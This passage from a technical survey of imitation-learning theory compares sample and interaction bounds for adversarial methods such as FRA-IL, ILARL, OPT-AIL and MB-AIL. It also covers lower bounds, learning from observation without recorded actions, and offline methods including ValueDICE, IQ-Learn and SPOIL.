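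If the learner knows an action well, $p$ is close to zero and the update is an ordinary one with a bonus. If it knows almost nothing about the action, $p$ is close to one and the fixed value $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces the unreliable estimate. The product $(1-p)\,b$ never exceeds one half, however large the bonus becomes. As a result, no action value exceeds $2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 200 at $\gamma=0.99$.

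Heaven makes the imagined MDP too attractive, which is safe for exploration but biases the learner. Moulin and colleagues bound the bias in a policy's rescaled return by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $p$ over the policy's occupancy measure. For small bonuses, $p$ is at most of order $b^2$, apart from a negligible remainder. The sum of the bonuses grows like $\sqrt K$, but the sum of their squares grows only logarithmically in $K$. The total bias therefore becomes insignificant compared with the accumulated bonuses as $K$ grows.

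The bonuses and the heaven probabilities are nonlinear in the features, so if they changed after every episode, the learner would again need its whole history to compute its policy. The algorithm therefore keeps them fixed until the determinant of $\Lambda$ has doubled, which indicates that the data have become substantially more informative. It then recomputes them and resets the policy to uniform. With $d=40$ and $10^{11}$ steps, the proof bounds the number of resets by about 4,300. Between resets, a vector of $d$ numbers and a $d\times d$ matrix describe the policy completely, whatever the number of states.

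### The guarantee for imitation

The imitation version, FRA-IL (feature Rmax adversarial imitation learning), combines this policy player with a simple reward player. After each episode, the reward player draws one state-action pair from the learner's occupancy measure, subtracts the pair's features from the expert's average features, and takes a gradient step in the direction of the difference. A single pair gives a very noisy but unbiased estimate, and the noise averages out over the rounds.

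The features that determine the reward may differ from those that determine the transitions, and the learner needs only the reward features of the expert's state-action pairs. If the reward doesn't depend on the actions, the learner doesn't need to observe the expert's actions. For example, it could learn to drive from a video that shows how the car moves but not how the driver turns the wheel. Behaviour cloning is impossible with such data because there are no actions to copy.

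If the reward weights have length at most $W$, Moulin and colleagues prove that the following amounts are enough, up to logarithms:

$$\text{expert samples: }\frac{W^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{episodes: }\frac{d^3}{(1-\gamma)^{4.5}\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The expert samples are independent draws from $\mu_E$. Both algorithms average the expert's features, but the newer bound on the number of demonstrations doesn't have ILARL's factor of $d$. ILARL's proof bounds the error in each feature and adds up the errors, while the newer proof bounds the length of the whole error vector. The factor returns if the weight vector can have length $\sqrt d$, as it can when each state-action pair has its own feature.

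Ignoring constants, the effective horizon at $\gamma=0.99$ contributes a factor of $10^{16}$ to ILARL's interaction count and $10^9$ to FRA-IL's. Part of this gap comes from how accuracy is scaled, and the factors fall to $10^8$ and $10^5$ if we measure accuracy as a fraction of the largest possible return. ILARL's count still grows with the fourth power of the accuracy required, while FRA-IL's grows with the square.

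The table compares guarantees, omitting constants and logarithms, for discounted problems. The last column gives the number of episodes for $d=40$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, using the largest possible $\beta$ for PPIL.

| Method | Assumptions | Expert data | Interaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (textbook bound) | Expert realizability | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ state-action pairs | None | 0 |
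| Primal-dual method of Kamoutsi and colleagues | Simulator, coherent value features | Order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ demonstrations | Order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations with simulator queries | – |
| PPIL | Linear MDP, persistent excitation | $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories | $d^2/(\beta^6(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^5)$ transitions, one per episode | $7\times10^{25}$ |
| ILARL | Linear MDP | $d/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories | $d^3/((1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4)$ transitions, one per episode | $6\times10^{16}$ |
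| FRA-IL | Linear MDP | $W^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ independent samples | $d^3/((1-\gamma)^{4.5}\varepsilon^2)$ episodes | $6\times10^{11}$ |

Episodes here average 100 steps. A simulator that runs a million steps per second would take about 200,000 years to run ILARL's count and about two years to run FRA-IL's.

FRA-IL's formula is itself a simplification. The leading terms of the regret bound behind it give

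$$\frac{d^3}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{d\ln A}{(1-\gamma)^{4.5}\varepsilon^2},$$

which is only about a billion episodes for the same problem with four actions. But the proof also contains terms that shrink like $1/K$, and one of them is $128\,d^3/((1-\gamma)^3K)$ even if we set every logarithm and unspecified constant to 1. Bringing that term alone below 10 takes about $8\times10^{11}$ episodes.

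Moulin and colleagues expect that the power of the effective horizon can be lowered fairly easily, for instance by updating the value and policy several times after each episode. They used a single update to keep the algorithm simple. The power of $\varepsilon$ can't be improved in either count when the learner sees only features.

### What the theorems still assume

Removing the exploration assumptions leaves four others in place. The first is that the learner knows the features in advance, so neither proof covers a neural network that learns its features during training.

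The transitions must also be exactly linear in these features. The bonus covers random error, which shrinks as data accumulate, but not the lasting bias from features that can't represent the transitions exactly. Using a separate feature for every state-action pair avoids that bias but requires far more episodes. For a town with 1,000 crossings and four directions, $d=4{,}000$, and FRA-IL's formula gives about $6\times10^{17}$ episodes for $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$.

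Third, the true reward has to belong to the class from which the reward player chooses, or at least come close to it.

Finally, the learner must be able to restart from $\nu_0$. Every episode ends with a restart, so the interaction count is also the number of times someone has to put the car back at a starting point. This takes almost no effort in a simulator, but it can be the most demanding part of training a physical robot.

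It is fair to ask whether discounted problems needed new algorithms at all. A learner could cut every episode after 461 steps, which at $\gamma=0.99$ loses at most 1% of the largest possible return, and run BRIG with discounted rewards. Since the cut-off grows like $1/(1-\gamma)$, up to a logarithm, BRIG's guarantee becomes

$$\frac{d^3}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, again up to logarithms. That is slightly better than FRA-IL's bound. But BRIG returns a separate rule for each of the 461 steps, and has no rule for the steps after them. Moulin and colleagues raise the same objection to truncating an older finite-horizon method called FAIL. Merging the 461 rules into one stationary policy would require the transition law, which the learner doesn't know. The practical gain from the discounted algorithms is therefore a single stationary policy that the user can run indefinitely.

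### Beyond linear features

Research on richer models has mostly used fixed-length episodes. An early example is OGAIL, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 for linear mixture MDPs, where the transition law is a weighted combination of known models and the learner has to find the weights. OGAIL needs on the order of $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Viano and colleagues note that a newer policy player would reduce the number of episodes to order $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

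Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, drop linearity altogether. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, takes a class of possible rewards and a class of possible action-value functions, either of which can be a neural network. Bonuses based on a covariance matrix are awkward to compute for a network, so OPT-AIL encourages exploration through the training objective. In each round, after the reward player has chosen $r_k$, the learner picks the functions $Q_1,\dots,Q_H$ that minimise

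$$\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[E_h(Q_h,Q_{h+1})-\min_{Q'}E_h(Q',Q_{h+1})\Big]-\lambda\max_aQ_1(s_1,a),$$

where $s_1$ is the fixed starting state and $E_h$ is the squared difference between $Q_h(s,a)$ and $r_k(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')$, added up over all recorded transitions at step $h$. It then acts greedily with respect to the result.

Subtracting the error of the best fit in the class corrects for randomness in the transitions. If an action leads with equal probability to states worth 0 and 10, even the correct value of 5 has a squared error of 25 on every transition. The best fit has nearly the same error, so the difference is close to zero for a correct function. The last term of the objective favors functions with a high value at the starting state, so the learner picks an optimistic function from those that fit the data about equally well and follows it. If the optimism was unjustified, the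 function will fit the new data poorly.

Three assumptions support the analysis. The reward class must contain the true reward. The value class must contain the best action values for every reward in the reward class, and it must also be closed under the Bellman update, so that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class. The number of demonstrations is then of order $H^2\ln N_R/\varepsilon^2$, and the number of episodes of order

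$$\frac{H^4\,d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\ln(N_QN_R)+H^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

$N_R$ and $N_Q$ count how many functions it takes to approximate every member of the reward class and the value class, respectively. The generalised eluder coefficient $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ measures, roughly, how often a function that fits all past data can still be badly wrong about the states that the next policy visits. For a large neural network it could be enormous, and the theorem would then guarantee little. But the theorem does show that efficient imitation doesn't require linearity. The method of Xu and colleagues also works with approximate solutions to the two optimisation problems, so it is easy to implement with ordinary gradient steps.

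Viano and colleagues sketch how to extend BRIG's approach to bilinear classes, a broad family of MDPs that includes linear ones, when episodes have a fixed length. With discounting, their approach needs exponential policies, and they leave open whether the estimation error can be controlled for such policies. The sketched algorithm also isn't computationally efficient in general.

Later papers on adversarial imitation continue to improve the finite-horizon theory. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that order $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations and order $1/\varepsilon$ interactions suffice, even when the expert randomises. Its objective includes a KL penalty on the policy and a quadratic penalty on the reward, so the rate doesn't apply directly to the ordinary value gap. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) studies pretraining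 the policy and the reward before adversarial training, also for episodes of fixed length.

Two other papers from 2026 are relevant to infinite-horizon imitation learning. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study games in which the transitions and rewards are linear from each player's point of view. Their learner first explores without rewards, in a warm-up phase that they say extends to infinite-horizon problems with minor adjustments. The learner can then ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches, which neither ILARL nor FRA-IL can do. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning with optimal worst-case regret, and smaller regret when outcomes vary little. It covers both average and discounted rewards. To serve as the policy player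 in an imitation game, such an algorithm would need a guarantee that also holds when the reward changes between rounds.

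## How close are the bounds to the best possible?

Under its guarantee, FRA-IL may need up to about 600 billion episodes in a problem with 40 features, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$. Either some problems are that hard, or a better algorithm or proof would lower this number. To find out how much improvement is possible, Moulin and colleagues proved two lower bounds for discounted linear MDPs, one for interaction and one for expert data. Both apply to a learner that sees only the features that determine the reward. If those features describe only the state, the learner sees features of the states the expert visits but not the expert's actions.

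### Imitation without recorded actions

Video demonstrations don't record the expert's actions, and a robot's recorded actions may be of little use to a slower robot. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for both situations. The guarantees below assume that the expert and learner share the same transition law, because otherwise the learner may be unable to match the expert's state occupancy.

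Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) gave the first guarantee for large problems of this kind in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. Their algorithm, FAIL (forward adversarial imitation learning), learns a policy for each step of a fixed-length episode, starting with the first:

1. Run the policies for the earlier steps, take a random action, and record the next state.
2. Reweight these records to estimate where any candidate policy for the current step would lead.
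3. Choose the candidate whose next states are hardest to distinguish from the expert's, using a known class of discriminators.

Sun and colleagues show that imitation from observations can be exponentially more efficient than ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose every crossing in a town leads to two new ones, and only one of the billion or so routes with 30 turns ends at a reward. A learner without demonstrations may have to try a large share of these routes, while one that has seen the expert's route only has to find out which action leads to the expert's next crossing at each of 30 crossings.

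FAIL needs on the order of $H^4\ln(|\Pi||\mathcal F|H)/\varepsilon^2$ expert trajectories and the same number of episodes, where $\mathcal F$ is the class of discriminators. It assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy and that $\mathcal F$ contains its value function. *MobILE* (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021) instead fits a model of the transitions and adds an exploration bonus. For a class $\mathcal R$ of rewards and a class $\mathcal P$ of transition models, it needs about $H^2\ln(|\mathcal R|H)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories and $H^5\ln|\mathcal P|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Moulin and colleagues note that MobILE's model-fitting step has no efficient implementation in several settings, including linear MDPs.

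### How much interaction is unavoidable?

The first lower bound uses an MDP with a good state and a bad state. Each step earns 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and runs start in the good state. Every action in the bad state leads back to the good state with probability $q=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 1% for $\gamma=0.99$. In the good state, one special action leads to the bad state with probability $q-x$, and every other action does so with probability $q$. The expert always takes the special action.

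The flow equation gives the expert's state occupancy in the good state:

$$\nu_E(\text{good})=\frac{2(1-\gamma)}{3(1-\gamma)-\gamma x}.$$

A policy that never takes the special action has an occupancy of $2/3$ there. For small $x$ and $\gamma$ near 1, the difference is about $2x/(9(1-\gamma))$. Multiplying by the effective horizon gives a value gap of about $2x/(9(1-\gamma)^2)$.

If the learner has unlimited demonstrations without actions, it knows $\nu_E$ exactly and therefore knows which state is good. But $\nu_E$ is the same whichever action is special, so the learner has to try the actions. In $n$ trials of an ordinary action, the number of departures from the good state varies by about $\sqrt{nq}$. To recognise the special action, the learner needs this variation to be smaller than the expected difference, $nx$, which requires about $q/x^2$ trials per action.

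If ignoring the special action costs $\varepsilon$, then $x\approx4.5(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$, and each action needs about $1/(20(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ trials. There are $A$ actions to test, and an episode lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. As a linear MDP, the example has $d=2A+2$ features, so the number of episodes is of order

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Moulin and colleagues make this argument rigorous by comparing the learner's data with data from a copy of the MDP in which $x=0$. The learner needs enough trials in total to test all $A$ possible positions of the special action thoroughly.

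### How many expert samples are unavoidable?

In the second example, the learner knows the exact transition law, so it would learn nothing from further interaction, but it doesn't know which state has the reward. Suppose a car starts on the north or south bank of a river with equal probability. Every action on either bank takes the car across with probability $q$, except one action on the north bank, which takes it across with probability $q-x$.

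There are two possible rewards. If the north bank earns 1 per step, the expert always takes the special action there, and its occupancy of the north bank is

$$\nu_E(\text{north})=\frac12+\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\frac{\gamma x}{2\big(3(1-\gamma)-\gamma x\big)}.$$

If the reward of 1 is on the south bank instead, the expert takes an ordinary action, and its occupancy is exactly $1/2$ on each bank. The learner has to decide whether to take the special action, and the wrong choice lowers its return by $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ under either reward. Taking the special action half the time lowers the return by about half as much in both cases.

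The learner therefore has to distinguish a frequency of $1/2+\Delta$ from one of $1/2$. The frequency in $n$ independent samples has a typical error of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, so $n$ must be of order $1/\Delta^2$. A loss of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to $\Delta=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$, which gives

$$n\approx\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=10$, the frequencies are 60% and 50%, and about 100 samples are enough. With $\varepsilon=1$, they are 51% and 50%, and the learner needs about 10,000.

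Seeing a sequence of states instead of a single state doesn't change this scaling unless the sequences are much longer than the effective horizon. The learner could count how often the car crosses the river, but a car crosses only about once in 100 steps, so the learner would still need a number of trajectories proportional to $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ to tell the two crossing rates apart.

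### The remaining gap

FRA-IL requires $W^2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ expert samples, which depends on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ in the same way as the lower bound. Moulin and colleagues also include the factor $W^2$ in the lower bound, but only by setting the reward on the better bank of their two-state example to $W$. If rewards can't exceed 1, the example has $W=1$. When each of $S$ states has its own reward, $W^2$ can be as large as $S$, and the two-state example doesn't show that this factor is necessary.

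The gap for interaction is much wider. FRA-IL's count exceeds the lower bound by a factor of

$$\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}},$$

or 160 million for $d=40$ and $\gamma=0.99$. At $\varepsilon=10$, the lower bound gives 4,000 episodes, before constants. The leading terms of FRA-IL's regret bound would reduce the gap to a factor of about 300,000 with four actions, if the smaller terms in the proof could be ignored.

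Moulin and colleagues expect that a lower power of the effective horizon is possible. They also expect more sophisticated estimators to improve the dependence on $d$, as they already have in finite-horizon reinforcement learning. The lower bound may also be too low, because its example is a tabular problem with a separate feature for each state-action pair, and a linear MDP in which actions share features might be harder to learn.

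### What recorded actions change

Both examples become easy if the demonstrations include actions, because the learner needs only one recorded action, in the good state or on the north bank, to know what to do, however many actions there are. The two lower bounds therefore do not apply to learners that see the expert's actions. Without recorded actions, the number of trials in the first example grows in proportion to $A$. *MobILE* also discusses an exponential gap between imitation with and without actions.

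When the expert's actions are recorded, behaviour cloning can learn without any interaction. If the expert is also deterministic, the number of demonstrations needed can grow like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. FRA-IL can't achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate even with recorded actions, because it uses only the average of the reward features.

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound for discounted problems with recorded actions. The setting has several deterministic experts with different priorities, such as one driver who values speed and another who values safety. Each expert's policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The paper's algorithm, MA-BC, clones each expert from that expert's own recordings, plus all experts' recordings in states where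 no disagreement has appeared.

Suppose the experts agree in $S_0$ states and differ in $S_1$. With $N_\ell$ state-action pairs from expert $\ell$ and $N$ pairs in total, the error in imitating that expert is at most of order

$$\frac{C_\ell\,S_0}{(1-\gamma)^2N}+\frac{S_1}{(1-\gamma)^2N_\ell}.$$

The error here is the shortfall from the Pareto front. The concentrability coefficient $C_\ell$ measures how much more often expert $\ell$ visits a shared state than the pooled data do. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for two experts, as long as neither term exceeds the largest loss possible in its part of the problem. The coefficient is therefore unavoidable for a learner that can't interact with the environment. FRA-IL explores the environment instead of relying on the data to cover these states.

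If the experts differ nearly everywhere, data from one doesn't help in learning another, and a cloner needs about $S/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ pairs from each. By FRA-IL's bound, a learner that sees only states and knows nothing else about the reward needs $S/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ expert samples. Ignoring constants, this is $1/\varepsilon$ times the cloner's count, so the two are equal at $\varepsilon=1$. The state-only learner needs ten times as many expert samples at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but only a tenth as many at $\varepsilon=10$, because it can interact with the environment.

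### When returns vary little

A learner that has recorded actions can still benefit from interaction. Li, Zhou and Zhang analyse this case for fixed-length episodes in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They assume that the transition law is the same at every step and that the total reward per episode lies between 0 and 1. In each round, their algorithm MB-AIL does the following:

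1. Run the latest policy for one episode and add its transitions to the data.
2. Update the reward with an online learning method, so that it favours the expert over the learner's policies.
3. Keep every transition model whose log-likelihood on the data is within a fixed margin of the best.
4. Among all policies and remaining models, choose the pair with the highest predicted return under the new reward.

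The last step makes the learner optimistic, as in OPT-AIL. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random.

Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the largest variance of the expert's return under any reward in the class, and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance for any policy the planning step can produce. The numbers of demonstrations and episodes that suffice are, up to logarithms,

$$N=\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln N_R}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ln N_R}{\varepsilon},\qquad K=\frac{1+\sigma^2D}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac D\varepsilon,\qquad D=d_E\ln N_P+\ln N_R.$$

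$N_R$ measures the size of the reward class, as in OPT-AIL's guarantee, and $N_P$ measures the size of the model class. The eluder dimension $d_E$ replaces the generalised eluder coefficient.

The variance matters because the average return over $N$ demonstrations has an error of about $\sigma_E/\sqrt N$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the expert's return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the formula gives $35\ln N_R$ demonstrations. If the standard deviation is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the formula gives about $10\ln N_R$, and nearly all of that comes from the $1/\varepsilon$ term.

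Even when the variance under the true reward is low, $\sigma_E^2$ can be large. For example, a driver may always get home on time but alternate between two routes. If the true reward depends only on arriving on time, the variance under it is zero, but $\sigma_E^2$ is large if the class also includes a reward for taking one of the routes. The variance is small for every reward in a rich class only if the demonstrations are nearly identical.

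Even if the policies and transitions are deterministic, so that both variances are zero, the number of episodes $K$ still contains a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term, which comes from the reward player's regret. Li and colleagues get a $1/\varepsilon$ rate for interaction only by leaving the error from this regret out of the target.

### How few episodes are enough with recorded actions?

Li and colleagues also prove lower bounds, using an MDP in which only the first action matters. The run starts in a random state. One part of the action has to resemble a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs, and a closer resemblance makes the run less likely to end in a state without reward. The other part has to suit the starting state under a second hidden pattern, which determines the reward. For accuracy $\varepsilon$, any learner needs at least the following numbers of demonstrations and episodes, up to constants:

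$$N\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K\ge\frac{\sigma^2(\ln|\mathcal P|)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{-N}.$$

The factor $e^{-N}$ appears because the recorded actions also contain information about the first pattern. With enough demonstrations, the learner does not need interaction. Li and colleagues conclude that MB-AIL's use of interaction is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, when demonstrations are few.

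The two inequalities give this conclusion little support. For $\varepsilon=0.005$, $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $2^{49}$ models, the bound on $K$ is about 4.6 million episodes without demonstrations, but it falls below one episode after 16 demonstrations. The first inequality requires about 4,000 demonstrations. The theorem's other bound on interaction decays more slowly, but with 4,000 demonstrations it is at most about 120 episodes. MB-AIL's upper bound is at least 136,000 episodes, so the gap between the lower and upper bounds is wide at any number of demonstrations that could achieve this accuracy.

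The upper bounds say more about when interaction pays. Li and colleagues compare MB-AIL's demand for demonstrations with the bounds that Foster and colleagues proved for cloning:

| Expert | Transitions | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomises | Either kind | $\sigma_E^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma_E^2\ln N_R/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma_E^2\ln N_R/\varepsilon^2$ |
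| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $\ln N_R/\varepsilon$ |

If the expert randomises, or if nothing is random, a learner that can interact with the environment needs fewer demonstrations whenever the reward class is much smaller than the policy class. If the reward class contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations, because it can solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It must still interact enough to learn the transitions, and the amount of interaction needed grows with the size of the model class.

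Cloning has the advantage when a simple, deterministic expert acts in a random environment. If roads close at random and the driver always responds to a given closure in the same way, a cloner needs to see each response only once. MB-AIL also has to estimate how often the closures happen, because they affect the expert's average return.

Adversarial methods can avoid the slower rate, at least in the tabular case. In tabular problems with random transitions, the adversarial method MB-TAIL needs only order $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations from a deterministic expert, because it counts visits only where it can't simulate the expert. The slower rate therefore comes from estimating the expert's returns by simple averaging. Li and colleagues include the MB-TAIL result in their summary of earlier work, but it is a counterexample to their claim that the gap between cloning and adversarial imitation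 is fundamental.

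## Can occupancies be matched without interacting with the environment?

GAIL, FRA-IL and MB-AIL all run their policies in the environment to learn which states and actions they visit. An offline learner has only the expert's demonstrations. It can estimate the expert's occupancy measure $\mu_E$ from them, but its own occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ depends on what happens after actions the expert never took. The flow equation allows the matching objective to be rewritten without $\mu_\pi$.

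### Replacing rewards with action values

In the matching game, the term an offline learner can't compute is its own average reward, $\langle\mu_\pi,r\rangle$. Suppose the reward player chooses a function $Q(s,a)$ instead of a reward, and the reward is then

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi),\qquad Q(s,\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

By the Bellman equations, $Q$ is the action-value function of $\pi$ under the reward $r_Q$. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so this change of variables loses nothing. The learner's average reward is now $1-\gamma$ times its value at the start, and the flow equation gives the expert's:

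$$\langle\mu_\pi,r_Q\rangle=(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,Q(s,\pi),$$

$$\langle\mu_E,r_Q\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi)\big]+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,Q(s,\pi).$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

$$\langle\mu_E-\mu_\pi,\,r_Q\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\big[Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi)\big]=:\mathcal L(\pi;Q).$$

Neither $\mu_\pi$ nor the transition law appears in $\mathcal L$, so the learner can estimate $\mathcal L$ from recorded state-action pairs and its own action probabilities in the recorded states.

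The transition law still matters, because it determines which functions $Q$ correspond to plausible rewards. Without it, the learner can't check whether $r_Q$ lies between 0 and 1. It can only require $Q$ to lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, as true action values do. With $\gamma=0.99$, this allows rewards from $-99$ to 100. Maximising over all such $Q$ gives

$$\max_Q\mathcal L(\pi;Q)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\nu_E(s)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_E(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)=\frac{p}{1-\gamma},$$

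where $p$ is the average action error on the expert's states. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ to return to the value gap gives $p/(1-\gamma)^2$, the squared bound for behaviour cloning. On a finite dataset, the same calculation shows that the best policy copies the recorded action frequencies in every recorded state. With no further restriction on $Q$, offline matching is therefore the same as cloning.

### ValueDICE

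The change of variables entered imitation learning with ValueDICE, an algorithm by Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*. It minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E)$, which is the maximum over functions $x$ of the learner's average of $x$ minus the logarithm of the expert's average of $e^x$. Setting $x=r_Q$ turns this into

$$\min_\pi\max_Q\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\,Q(s,\pi)-\ln\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\,e^{r_Q(s,a)}\Big].$$

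For the best $Q$, $r_Q$ equals $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_E)$ up to a constant. Actions with a high $Q$ therefore lead to state-action pairs that the learner visits too often, and the policy learns to avoid these actions. ValueDICE alternates gradient steps on $Q$ and $\pi$, and uses the recorded next state in place of the average over $P$.

Because the logarithm is outside the average, small batches give biased gradients. If $e^{r_Q}$ is 1 on half the data and 55 on the other half, the logarithm of the average is 3.3, but the logarithms computed from batches of one pair average 2.0. Kostrikov and colleagues found that correcting the bias made little difference in their tests. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists the bias as one of three faults of the method. Another is that the change of variables relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. According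 to *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), the samples must come from a stationary state-action distribution. Its tests on the simulated robot HalfCheetah used demonstrations from several reinforcement-learning algorithms, and ValueDICE failed to learn the expert's policy from some of them.

The third fault concerns a version of ValueDICE that interacts with the environment. In this version, the learner's past data makes up 10% of both distributions, so that the learner gets some guidance in states the expert never visited. Sun and colleagues object that this changes the matching problem, although the expert's policy remains an optimal solution.

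Kostrikov and colleagues also reported that ValueDICE outperformed cloning with a single expert trajectory and no interaction. This seemed to conflict with the worst-case lower bound for offline learners, which is of order $S/((1-\gamma)^2m)$ for $m$ independent pairs, because cloning already achieves that bound up to logarithmic factors. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) investigated the source of the advantage.

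Li and colleagues proved that for $\gamma=0$ and finitely many states, the cloned policy is an optimal solution of ValueDICE's offline objective. Next states have no effect in that case, so the objective only compares action frequencies in the recorded states. The proof doesn't extend to $\gamma>0$, but they also show that for fixed-length episodes and one expert trajectory, cloning is the only optimal solution when the learner minimises the sum of absolute differences between occupancies.

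Their experiments support this explanation. ValueDICE with $\gamma=0$ could still outperform the original version of cloning, so the advantage can't have come from planning ahead. ValueDICE also regularises its policy network, and performed poorly without this. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, made cloning perform as well as ValueDICE.

### IQ-Learn

ValueDICE still trains two networks against each other. IQ-Learn, by Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, needs only one when there are finitely many actions. It applies the change of variables to Ho and Ermon's objective, which includes an entropy bonus. For a given $Q$, the best policy then has an explicit formula:

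$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)},\qquad V_Q(s)=\ln\sum_ae^{Q(s,a)}.$$

Substituting this policy leaves a concave function of $Q$, with no inner game to solve. With a quadratic reward penalty of weight $1/(4\alpha)$, the offline version maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\Big[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)\Big]-\frac1{4\alpha}\sum_{s,a}\mu_E(s,a)\Big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_Q(s')\Big]^2.$$

The first bracket equals $\ln\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, so the first sum is the log-likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises. The second sum penalises large implied rewards and is the only term that depends on the recorded next states. It partly restores the limit on rewards that the change of variables removed, but only for state-action pairs the expert visits.

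Garg and colleagues prove that the full problem has a unique solution when states and actions are finite. They don't say how many demonstrations are needed for a given value gap.

### SPOIL

The first such guarantee for a method that learns action values directly from expert data came with SPOIL (saddle-point offline imitation learning), which Moulin and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*. Let $\hat{\mathcal L}$ be the average of $Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi)$ over $n$ pairs drawn independently from $\mu_E$. SPOIL starts from the uniform policy and repeats two updates for $K$ rounds:

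1. The critic finds the function in a known class $\mathcal Q$ that gives the expert the largest advantage, $Q_k=\arg\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi_k;Q)$.
2. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_k(s,a)}$ and rescales.

It then returns one of the $K$ policies at random.

The analysis assumes action-value realizability, which means that $\mathcal Q$ contains the action-value function $Q^\pi$ of every policy $\pi$. The critic doesn't try to estimate $Q^{\pi_k}$. It only has to make sure that its own choice gives the expert at least as large an advantage as $Q^{\pi_k}$ would. If $\Delta_k$ is the largest difference between $\mathcal L(\pi_k;Q)$ and $\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi_k;Q)$ over the class, the proof takes three lines:

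$$\begin{aligned}(1-\gamma)\big[J(\pi_E)-J(\pi_k)\big]&=\mathcal L(\pi_k;Q^{\pi_k})\le\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi_k;Q^{\pi_k})+\Delta_k\\&\le\hat{\mathcal L}(\pi_k;Q_k)+\Delta_k\\&\le\mathcal L(\pi_k;Q_k)+2\Delta_k.\end{aligned}$$

The equality is the performance-difference lemma. The second line holds because $Q_k$ maximises $\hat{\mathcal L}$, and the other two inequalities replace the true average with its estimate and then the estimate with the true average. Averaged over the rounds, $\mathcal L(\pi_k;Q_k)$ is the actor's regret against the expert, which is at most $\sqrt{2\ln A/K}/(1-\gamma)$ for $A$ actions. Running more rounds lowers this bound without any new data.

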